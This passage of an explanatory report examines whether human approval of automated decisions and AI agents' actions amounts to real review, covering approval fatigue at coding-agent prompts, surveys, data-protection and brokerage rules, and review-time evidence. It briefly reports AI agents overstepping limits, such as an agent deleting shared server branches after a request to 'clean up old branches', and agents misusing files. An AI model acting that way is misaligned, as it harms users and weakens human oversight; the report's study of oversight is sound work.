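To see whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' pull requests and 37.8% of the human ones. By June, the approval rate had risen about 10 points for agents' pull requests and fallen to 29.1% for human ones. This counts against general leniency, but the rates could also have diverged because programmers gave agents more of the easy jobs and kept the hard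 ones. The comparison is also between groups, and only 26 reviewers had enough reviews of agents' code in both periods to be compared individually.

Yu and colleagues used size to control for difficulty, and found that the median number of changed lines stayed flat. Size is a rough measure of difficulty, since one line in a payment system can need more thought than 300 lines of test data. The researchers also tried to separate experience from the passing of time, and found that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done but barely changed with the date. Experience and time are hard to separate, though, because both increase together for any one reviewer.

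Nobody measured whether the code improved, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. The main agents' developers updated them during 2025, and if the updates improved the code, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits their results best, but acknowledge that they cannot establish the cause. Only five of the 400 reviewers approved everything they saw.

### What the 93% figure leaves out

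Approval is far more common at the permission prompt. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent, approve 93% of its prompts, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97% without explaining the difference.

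Neither post gives the number of requests that deserved refusal, and without it a high approval rate can't show whether people reviewed well or badly. Dangerous requests are probably rare. For its tests, Anthropic collected just 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude harm that nobody noticed. Some dangerous requests do get past people. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and user review played a part in 105 of them.

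The approval rate also covers only requests that reached a person. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. As with U.S. Bank's capped alerts, the log has no entry for a review when nobody was asked to do one.

Users rely on automatic approval more as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a usage study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They may have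 switched from approving each step to watching the work and stopping it when it went wrong. Some of the increase could be refusals in another form, because a user who gets no prompts has to interrupt the agent to stop it. A log that counted only answers to prompts would not record these interruptions.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

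The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline over a session. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may have been overrepresented among those who saw the dangerous command late, unless its timing was random, which Anthropic does not specify. Anthropic also had a product to support, an automated check that was replacing most prompts. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic made it the default on its individual and team plans from 14 August. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

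### Why developers skim the prompts

In two surveys, developers described how they handle these requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

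Interviewees mostly blamed repetition and hurry. One was tired of clicking something "every 10 seconds", which defeated the purpose of a fast tool. Another had paid close attention until the requests began to look alike, but said that "after that, I stopped caring". A third said that with a deadline three hours away, he would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

About three quarters of the survey respondents said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they do what they say, they could be reviewing the important requests reasonably well even though their average level of attention is low. But most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command, which gives some reason for doubt.

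Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how they review code and approve agents' actions. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 61% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A firm therefore can't assume that an employee who reviews code carefully is also careful when approving an agent's actions.

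Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review requests more closely. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear more about such problems and approve more requests. Developers who checked the changed lines of code were less likely to approve without close review some of the riskier actions, including destructive commands, which may mean that having something concrete to look at helps.

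Only 20% of the 203 said they logged or audited what their agents did. Some tools keep a history automatically, so the share of agents with some record is probably higher. But the case against Centeno depended on an audit trail that he could not alter, and a developer's employer may have nothing comparable if questions arise later. Developers seem to see the need, since 57.9% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey wanted persistent information or audit logs.

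Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behavior, which probably makes the respondents look more careful than they are. Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, and offered $6 for a valid response. They received 583 submissions and discarded 251 because people had finished too quickly, mostly in under 13 minutes for a survey meant to take 20 to 30. The panel applied a similar minimum feasible time to Centeno's reports.

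### Fewer prompts through standing rules

If repetition is the problem, one remedy is to let people decide once and reuse the decision. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study run in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven actions, which Yan called overreach, went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

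One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model had not already allowed, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data).

| Permission design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Total time per person |
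|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Reusable rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

The rules cut the number of prompts, but the group that used them blocked the least overreach. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still led to a prompt, which they usually approved. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group.

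It isn't clear why the rules group said yes more often than the others. People who chose "never" had already removed some of the requests they would have refused, so the remaining prompts went to more willing participants. This can't explain the whole gap. Of all its overreach actions, including those that never reached a prompt, the rules group approved 54% at a prompt, while the group that saw every action approved 40%. Perhaps people who had just set rules felt already protected.

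The difference from the every-action group remained statistically significant after Yan's corrections, but the difference from the automated group did not. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, though excluding them gave a similar result. Nobody's money or data was at stake. The four categories may also have been too broad, since one rule about spending can't allow the airport ride but block the lounge pass.

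"Overreach" is also a debatable label for some of the actions. One was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. The call was allowed by 88% of the people who were asked to approve each action, and many may have been glad of the help. An auditor who counted those approvals as failures of review would be assuming that users wanted nothing beyond the task they had set.

### How an approver differs from an alert analyst

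Like analysts who review alerts, people who approve agents' actions see many similar items, most of them probably harmless, so they get used to finding nothing. The people in Yan's first group averaged about eight seconds per prompt, not much longer than the five or six seconds per alert that Velocity's staff would have had after its new software arrived. However, a prompt about a calendar entry takes far less work to review than an alert about spoofing.

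The main difference is that the approver often wants the action to go ahead. Reyes asked for the script, and every refusal delays it. An analyst who reviews a stranger's transfers usually has no stake in whether they go through, though a manager may want the queue cleared. The closest parallel among the brokerages is Regal, which chose a branch manager to watch a customer that he himself had wanted. A user who approves the steps of a task they set is in effect supervising themselves, which FINRA forbids supervisors to do.

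Overload is also harder to detect at a permission prompt than in an alert queue. Analysts who fall behind leave a backlog of alerts. An agent that needs permission usually waits for it, so an overworked user has a reason to respond immediately, and the log shows an answer for every request. Pull requests can pile up as alerts do, which may be why the reviews that Yu and colleagues studied came later and later.

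An approver may have more reason than an analyst to be careful when the approver's own files are at risk, but the loss may fall on someone else. If the folder that Reyes's agent proposes to delete holds the documents behind a SAR, and she approves the deletion quickly to finish her script, the firm could be in breach of its duty to keep them.

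## What do rules on automated decisions and AI accept as evidence of human review?

European data protection law has long had to distinguish real review from nominal approval, because some of its duties apply only when software decides alone. A company can try to avoid those duties by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. The EU's AI Act and US brokerage rules instead require human oversight. Under any of these laws and rules, a firm may have to show more than a person's name in a log.

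### Article 22 and token reviewers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of an online credit application is a typical example. Article 22 could also cover an AI agent that shuts a customer's account, but it would not normally cover one that deletes old files, because that is not a decision about a person.

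The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) explain how the EU's data protection authorities read the word "solely" in Article 22. The Working Party, their joint advisory body, treated the article as a general ban with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. It warned that companies cannot avoid the ban by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies computer-generated profiles without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

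The Working Party also wanted companies to record how far people are involved, and at what stage, in the data protection impact assessment. That assessment covers a whole process rather than individual decisions, so it can show what review the company planned but not whether Reyes read a particular file on 14 March. Canaccord had also assigned daily reviews, and only a log of Centeno's clicks showed that he had skipped them.

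### Why two reviewers at Uber were not enough

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to judge evidence of human review in a case against Uber. Uber's software had flagged several drivers for suspected fraud, and Uber had deactivated their accounts. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, the drivers received a notice accusing them of fraud and lost significant income. They asked Uber for information about their data. The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the logic behind solely automated decisions, so the drivers' right to one depended on whether a person had made the decisions about them.

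Uber said that a specialist risk team investigated the software's fraud signals, and that at least two employees had to agree before it permanently deactivated an account. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court held that Uber had failed to show that the employees' part was more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and none of them had spoken to the drivers.

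The court found that Uber hadn't proved enough about what the employees did, not that they never looked at the files. Uber had to show that its reviews were real, whereas in Centeno's case FINRA had to prove that the reviews had not happened. A company with careful reviewers could therefore easily lose under the Dutch approach if its records were poor, while vague records could help a company with careless reviewers win under the American one.

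As with Weller's signature under Reyes's line, Uber's second employee may have relied on the first, and both may have relied on the software. Training records and notes on each driver's file would have been better evidence, if Uber had them.

The absence of a conversation, which was one of the court's reasons, would prove less about the review of a money-laundering alert. Reyes can ask Hale where his money came from, but she may not tell him about a suspicious activity report, so she can't discuss her real concern with him as a fraud reviewer could with a driver.

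The court ruled the same day on Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator reports that Ola's drivers wanted to know about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated journeys. The court ordered Ola to explain how it used the scores and profiles in automated decisions. A reviewer at the end of this process may see only the journeys or drivers that the software has already ranked.

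Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court also rejected trade secrets as a reason for withholding information needed to explain the decisions. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. The drivers had won the right to an explanation, but the court had not cleared them of fraud.

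### The UK test applies to every decision

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that the country kept after leaving the EU. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Erskine-Fox dates the change to 5 February 2026 in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* and describes it as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

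A UK company can therefore often do without a human reviewer. It must then tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. A US brokerage has no such choice, because FINRA requires supervision whether or not the customer can appeal. The UK company most at risk is one that keeps nominal reviewers, believes they exempt it from the rules, and so never offers the safeguards.

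The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A permission prompt that someone always approves would pass that test, because the person could have refused, but it could fail the test for companies, which depends on what the person did.

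The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the test for human review by companies in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer has to assess the decision before the company applies it, when the assessment can still affect the outcome. They should be able to influence the decision, have the discretion and authority to alter it, and have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. They should also take into account the data behind the decision.

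The ICO wants reviewers to do this every time. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. This would limit the approach of sampling 300 alerts and closing the rest as a class. A firm could probably still close harmless alerts this way, since closing them has little effect on the customer. But the ICO lists freezing a bank account for suspected fraud as a decision that can be significant. If software froze 1,000 accounts and Reyes checked 50, the other 950 freezes would be solely automated.

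Companies should also "keep a record of how the human was involved". The line for alert 4417 contains the reviewer's name, the date and a stock reason, which show very little about how the reviewer was involved. But the ICO does not list what the record must contain. This version of the guidance, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is a draft dated 31 March 2026 that is under consultation and will inform a later statutory code. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that settle which cases count as meaningful involvement.

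Employers have struggled to apply the test. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* examines how they used software that scores job applicants. Most thought the software only supported their managers' decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice it was making them. The ICO gives the example of a manager who was trained to review every candidate but concentrates on those the software marks "green" and glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each one.

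The manager may review the green candidates properly, so an auditor who sampled only successful candidates might find nothing wrong. The auditor needs to check the rejections, just as an auditor at a brokerage needs to check the closed alerts. The ICO also doesn't explain how long a manager must look at a case for it to count as more than a glance.

### What the AI Act will require firms to log

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

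Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor how the system operates. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

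Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. That might be too short to expose a case like Centeno's, since he clicked through the wash-sale reports in May 2019 and FINRA's examination of the firm's monitoring began in late 2020. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires, probably for longer.

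None of the three articles imposes a general duty to record how well a person reviewed anything. A deployer could keep a complete log of what the system did and show that its overseer had attended suitable training, yet have no evidence that the overseer read the output.

The Act comes closest to such a duty for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Except in some police and border work, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The log must identify those people, the data that produced the match, and when each use of the system began and ended. An investigator could compare these times with the number of matches, but they cover the use of the system rather than each verification. The log also need not show what each verifier examined or whether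 they initially disagreed.

The two-person rule is similar to the arrangement Uber described. Under the Act, too, a deployer would have to be ready to show that both people were competent, and a second signature alone would not prove that they had checked separately.

Most of the activity in the earlier cases would fall outside these duties. The Act's entry on creditworthiness exempts software that detects financial fraud, and an ordinary coding agent is covered only if a company uses it for one of the purposes the Act lists.

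### FINRA's questions about AI agents

In the United States, FINRA added a topic area on generative AI, *GenAI*, to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). There, FINRA states that its rules are technologically neutral and continue to apply. A firm that uses AI in its supervisory system must still have a reasonably designed system under Rule 3110, and its procedures "may consider the integrity, reliability and accuracy of the AI model".

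FINRA warns that AI agents may act without human validation, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, or take so many steps that their results are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to put a "human in the loop", how to track an agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. For generative AI in general, its suggestions include logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used.

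Firms "may wish to consider" these suggestions, so ignoring one does not by itself break a rule. The suggestions also concern the agent's conduct more than the reviewer's. A brokerage could follow the tracking suggestion by storing every command an agent ran, and still not know whether Weller read any of them before approving them.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, describes agents that firms are beginning to explore for monitoring trades and money-laundering alerts. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) dates the post to 27 January. At a firm with such an agent, software might do all of Reyes's work, leaving Weller's signature as the only human part of the review. Ruppert warns that agents may lack the transparency and predictability on which traditional supervision relies, but says the post creates no new requirements.

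Judging by the titles of its *Notices*, FINRA had issued no regulatory notice specifically on AI agents by 1 December 2026, although it had promised guidance on AI tools in its October agenda. It may not need a new rule to bring a case. FINRA penalised Velocity for an unreasonable supervisory system even though it had no rule on how many alerts one person can review, and it could bring the same charge against a brokerage whose staff approved thousands of an agent's actions without reading them.

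International bodies have concentrated on when a person should approve an AI agent's actions. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, issued final guidance on AI in October 2026. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that, under this guidance, firms should define when an agent must seek human approval, based on the risk of the use. The board also dropped a recommendation to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees" and stressed that agents reason differently from people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

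IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, sorts AI systems by how much people are involved. Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services* summarizes the difference between two of these types. A system with a "human in the loop" acts only if someone approves, and one with a "human on the loop" acts unless someone objects. These labels describe only who has to click, so a "human in the loop" system works much like one with no human involvement if the person approves everything unread.

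### Competence, information, authority and time

The table compares what the regimes expect of a reviewer. The UK entries come from the ICO's draft, and the FINRA entries come from the general supervision rule.

| Regime | Competence | Information | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Competence to change the decision; Uber had to show its reviewers' qualifications | All the relevant data | Power to change the decision | Before the decision applies; no minimum |
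| UK | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | The data and factors behind the decision | Discretion and power to alter the decision | Before the decision applies; no minimum |
| AI Act | Competence, training and support | Ability to interpret the output | Power to override or stop the system | No minimum |
| FINRA | A registered principal | Enough to focus on the likeliest violations | Authority to carry out supervisory duties | "Capacity and time" when one principal runs several offices |

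Firms can most easily produce evidence of competence, because a certificate or training record exists before any review begins, but it is weak evidence about a particular review. Regal assigned two registered principals to watch its troublesome customer, yet it could show almost no reviews.

Documents can also make a supervisor's authority look simpler than it is. SW Financial's procedures named Cacace as the supervisor, but its owners ignored most of what he recommended. His crossed-out notes showed this, which a job description would not have done.

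The European rules set strict requirements for information but don't require a record of what the reviewer opened. A company can have all the relevant data in its system while the approval screen shows only a score.

All four regimes are weakest on time. The ICO considers when a review takes place, but none of the four sets a minimum length or generally requires firms to record how long a review took. Yet timings were the main evidence against Centeno's reviews, and the number of alerts per member of staff made Velocity's look impossible.

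### Should rules name the evidence?

More specific rules would help firms that are trying to comply. The employers the ICO examined mostly believed they had meaningful human involvement, and they were mostly wrong. Participants at the ICO's roundtable said that a key challenge was showing that human involvement was not token. Two Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about Uber's review process, so even a good lawyer might have struggled to advise the company beforehand. A rule that listed the necessary records would also help inspectors, who could compare firms without arguing about what "meaningful" means.

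Reviewers adapt to a measure once they know about it. If a rule required 30 seconds per approval, some would open the item and wait without reading it. Centeno's log already shows plausible times for 27 reports that he admitted he had not reviewed. A fixed minimum would also suit few jobs, because tracing the customers behind a possible wash sale takes far longer than refusing an agent's request to delete a shared server.

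Dechert (2026) reports that the UK Financial Conduct Authority's new guidance on AI gives examples of good and poor practice but sets no prescriptive requirements, and that the regulator expects different things of firms of different sizes. A small firm therefore doesn't have to build the controls of a large bank. But general standards leave more to the regulator's judgement after something has gone wrong, which was Barrentine's complaint about FINRA and alert settings.

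These positions conflict less if the rule specifies what to record but not how much review is enough. The AI Act does this for face matching. It requires a record of the verifiers' names and the times of use but sets no minimum time per match. A similar rule for agents could require firms to record the request as the reviewer saw it, who the reviewer was, when they opened and answered it, and any decision by someone else to overrule the reviewer. An inspector would then judge whether, for example, a four-second approval was reasonable for that request.

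Such a rule would still have drawbacks. Firms would hold detailed records of how their employees work, which managers could use to push people to go faster. Some firms would treat a complete record as proof of a good review. Software can write most of the entries in these records automatically, so reviewers would lose little time to them. Without the records, a company in Uber's position may have only a description of its process, and an inspector may have no way to tell whether anyone followed it.

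## Can the time spent on a review show whether it was real?

A recorded time too short for a review can show that none happened, as with Centeno's wash-sale reports. A long time is much weaker evidence that someone did the review, because people can leave an item open without reading it. Most of the research on this comes from hospitals, where software has timed doctors' responses to more than a million pop-up warnings.

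### What the clock measures

Suppose an alert reaches Reyes's queue at 9:00. She opens it at 14:00, reads for four minutes, takes a ten-minute phone call, reads for another minute and closes the alert at 14:15. The elapsed time, from arrival to closing, is five hours and 15 minutes. The time on screen, from opening to closing, is 15 minutes. Her active review time, which she spends working on the open alert, is five minutes.

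Almost any system can calculate elapsed time, which needs only time stamps for the item's arrival and outcome. Time on screen also needs a time stamp for when the reviewer opened the item, which eQube recorded. To measure active review time, the software has to detect when the reviewer switches to another window or stops typing and scrolling, and pause the timer after, say, a minute without activity. The result is only an estimate, because the timer will sometimes pause while someone is reading a long page without touching the mouse.

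Elapsed time is weak evidence of how much effort a reviewer made. In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, elapsed time may have grown because reviewers put off routine requests, or because agents had begun submitting them at different times of day.

But elapsed time can help show that a review didn't happen, because it sets a maximum on how long the reviewer could have spent. If an agent submits a change at 10:00:00 and Weller approves it at 10:00:20, he spent at most 20 seconds examining the finished change, whichever screen he used. An investigator who wants to show that a review didn't happen should therefore use this maximum, while a firm that wants to show that one did should rely on active review time, which leaves out the phone call.

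### The minimum-feasible-time test

Suppose a reviewer has *T* minutes and signs off *n* items, each of which would take a competent person at least *m* minutes to review. If *T* is less than *n* × *m*, the claim that they fully reviewed every item is not credible. They could have fully reviewed at most *T*/*m* items.

If Reyes closes 60 alerts in 20 minutes and each takes at least two minutes to review, she can fully review at most ten. She must have closed at least 50 without a full review, though the timing doesn't show which ones.

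The result depends on *m*, which a firm can set by timing competent people on old items whose correct outcome it knows. It should leave out anyone who got the answer wrong and use one of the fastest remaining times. If it used the average, many honest reviewers would fail on individual items. People who know they are being timed may work differently from usual.

Investigators can instead ask the reviewer for an estimate, as FINRA's lawyers did with Centeno. The reviewer will find it hard to dispute their own estimate later, but a reviewer who guesses why the investigator is asking has a reason to give a low one.

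A third option is to set a minimum time so short that nobody could call it unfair, like the one second per transaction that FINRA's panel allowed Centeno. Such a low minimum protects honest reviewers, but it also passes many empty reviews. A firm could reasonably use two minimums, a very low one for accusing someone of making a false record and a more realistic one for choosing which reviews to recheck.

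### Approving 400 lines in 20 seconds

Suppose a coding agent changes 400 lines and Weller approves the change 20 seconds after it arrives. He would have had to read 20 lines a second to see the whole change.

If a person can skim five lines of code a second, or read one line closely every two seconds, skimming the whole change would take 80 seconds and reading it closely more than 13 minutes. In the time he took, Weller could have skimmed only 100 lines or closely read ten, so he fails the test at both speeds.

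But perhaps 380 of the lines are a list of version numbers that another program generated, and the firm's policy lets reviewers skip such lists. In that case, Weller had only 20 lines to read.

| Lines to read | Skimming, five lines a second | Close reading, two seconds a line |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80 seconds | 13 minutes 20 seconds |
| 20 | 4 seconds | 40 seconds |

If a reviewer has only 20 lines to read, 20 seconds is enough to skim them but not to read them closely. The firm has to decide which lines a reviewer must read, and how closely, before it can call an approval too fast. It should also measure reading speeds on its own code, because the skimming and close-reading speeds used here are assumptions.

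If Weller had signed off on the 400 lines after 15 minutes, he would have passed at either speed, even if he had spent that time at lunch.

### How long doctors look at pop-up warnings

Hospital software interrupts doctors with warnings that they must answer or close before they can go on. *Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) proposed evaluating these warnings by their dwell time, which is how long each one stays open on screen.

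Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, measured how long about 1.2 million alerts stayed open at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. They left out any alert open for more than ten minutes, because the doctor might have gone to do something else. Doctors closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds.

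Three seconds is enough to read some of these alerts, such as a reminder to offer sunglasses to a patient with dilated pupils. A longer one, at 26 words, warned that a patient had orders for both an anticoagulant and an epidural, with an instruction to check with anaesthesiology before going ahead. Alerts about patient safety stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for the other kinds. Elias and colleagues think that many closures in under two seconds were habitual, but they could not rule out that doctors had understood the message that quickly. They also didn't test whether doctors who looked longer made better decisions.

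Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied a single alert at a Singapore hospital, which asked whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. The hospital's 1,152 doctors dismissed 91% of 66,049 alerts. They dismissed 72.5% of all the alerts in under three seconds and 13% in under one second, which Wang and colleagues considered too short to take in the content. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds on a doctor's first alert to 2.4 seconds on the 60th.

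By the 60th alert, though, a doctor hardly needed to read the text. The alert returned every time a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone removed the catheter or gave a reason for keeping it. Some of the quick dismissals may have come from doctors who had already decided about the catheter at the bedside. Clicking "dismiss" also made no claim that the doctor had considered the catheter, so it wasn't a false sign-off. Still, in the survey reported in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts without reading them.

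Neither hospital study shows how many of the quick responses were wrong. Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020) could check this in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* because they used fictional patients and knew the right answers. In their experiment, 127 university students each ordered 60 medications, with alerts on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders, depending on the group. All the students then made the same 20 further orders, which set off the same ten alerts. About half of these alerts pointed to a real error, and the students were supposed to cancel those orders and override the other alerts.

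On those ten alerts, students who had earlier seen few alerts took a median of 15.6 seconds and got 86.7% right. Those who had seen the most took 10.2 seconds and got 86.2% right. Time spent on an alert was not significantly associated with a correct response, so nobody could have used these times to identify the students who made good decisions.

But the experiment doesn't show that three seconds would have been enough. Overriding every alert would have given a student only about half the right answers, so most of them were evidently paying attention. Even in the fastest group, three quarters of responses took at least 5.4 seconds, longer than most of those at Duke or in Singapore. The experiment therefore compared times that were probably already sufficient with longer ones. The participants were also students with limited clinical knowledge, and the researchers had told them to work as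 quickly as possible.

Researchers haven't agreed on another measure of inattention either. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in measurable terms. They recommend looking for a large and lasting fall in the share of alerts that people answer appropriately. Measuring that requires someone to judge whether the answers were appropriate, so a log of times isn't enough.

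### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica reported this in 2023 with The Capitol Forum, citing internal documents and interviews. Software called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and flagged any mismatch. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

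At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If opening and reading a patient's file takes at least 30 seconds, Cigna's doctors could have read at most 12,000 files in that time, or 4% of the cases denied.

Even without the timings, the number of denials strongly suggests that the reviews were not real. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had worked eight hours every weekday and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Cigna's managers could have done the same calculation, because the company produced a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each doctor had handled.

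Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said these decisions came after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It declined to give further details.

The minimum time for a review depends on what the doctor claimed by signing. If the claim was only that a diagnosis was not on Cigna's list for a certain test, software could check it almost instantly. But Cigna wrote to one patient, Nick van Terheyden, that his $350 vitamin D test was not "medically necessary", and a medical director had signed the letter. A second or two is far too short for a medical director to examine patient records and use their expertise, which state regulators told ProPublica they expect such doctors to do.

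Van Terheyden's appeal also shows that a longer review can go wrong. A second Cigna doctor considered the case and upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. But the test was meant to find out whether he had a deficiency, and it found that he did. An outside reviewer later ruled that the test was necessary, and Cigna paid.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The Hospitalist reports that they accuse it of breaking the state's rules by failing to review insurance claims in a "thorough, fair, and objective" way. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case go ahead but dismissed the legal claims over denied benefits, which the plaintiffs could amend, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025).

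InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge found three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim PxDx had denied their treatment, after Cigna submitted an affidavit from one of its doctors. An average over 300,000 claims can't show what happened to a particular patient's claim, so the patient needs a record linking that claim to a batch.

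The case was still unresolved in August 2026, when both sides filed the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. Another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

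### Fast experts and easy items

Experienced reviewers can sometimes recognise a harmless item at a glance, so a minimum review time based on beginners would be unfair to them. In Singapore, though, interns and senior specialists had similar response times, so seniority explained little of the speed. Practice with the particular alert mattered more, and it can produce either skill or a habit of not looking.

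To tell quick but real reviews from perfunctory ones, a firm can give the same old alerts to several experienced people. If Reyes normally takes 20 seconds over a kind of alert for which her equally experienced colleagues need at least two minutes, someone should redo a sample of her reviews. If she has found a better method, she can explain it, and her decisions should hold up.

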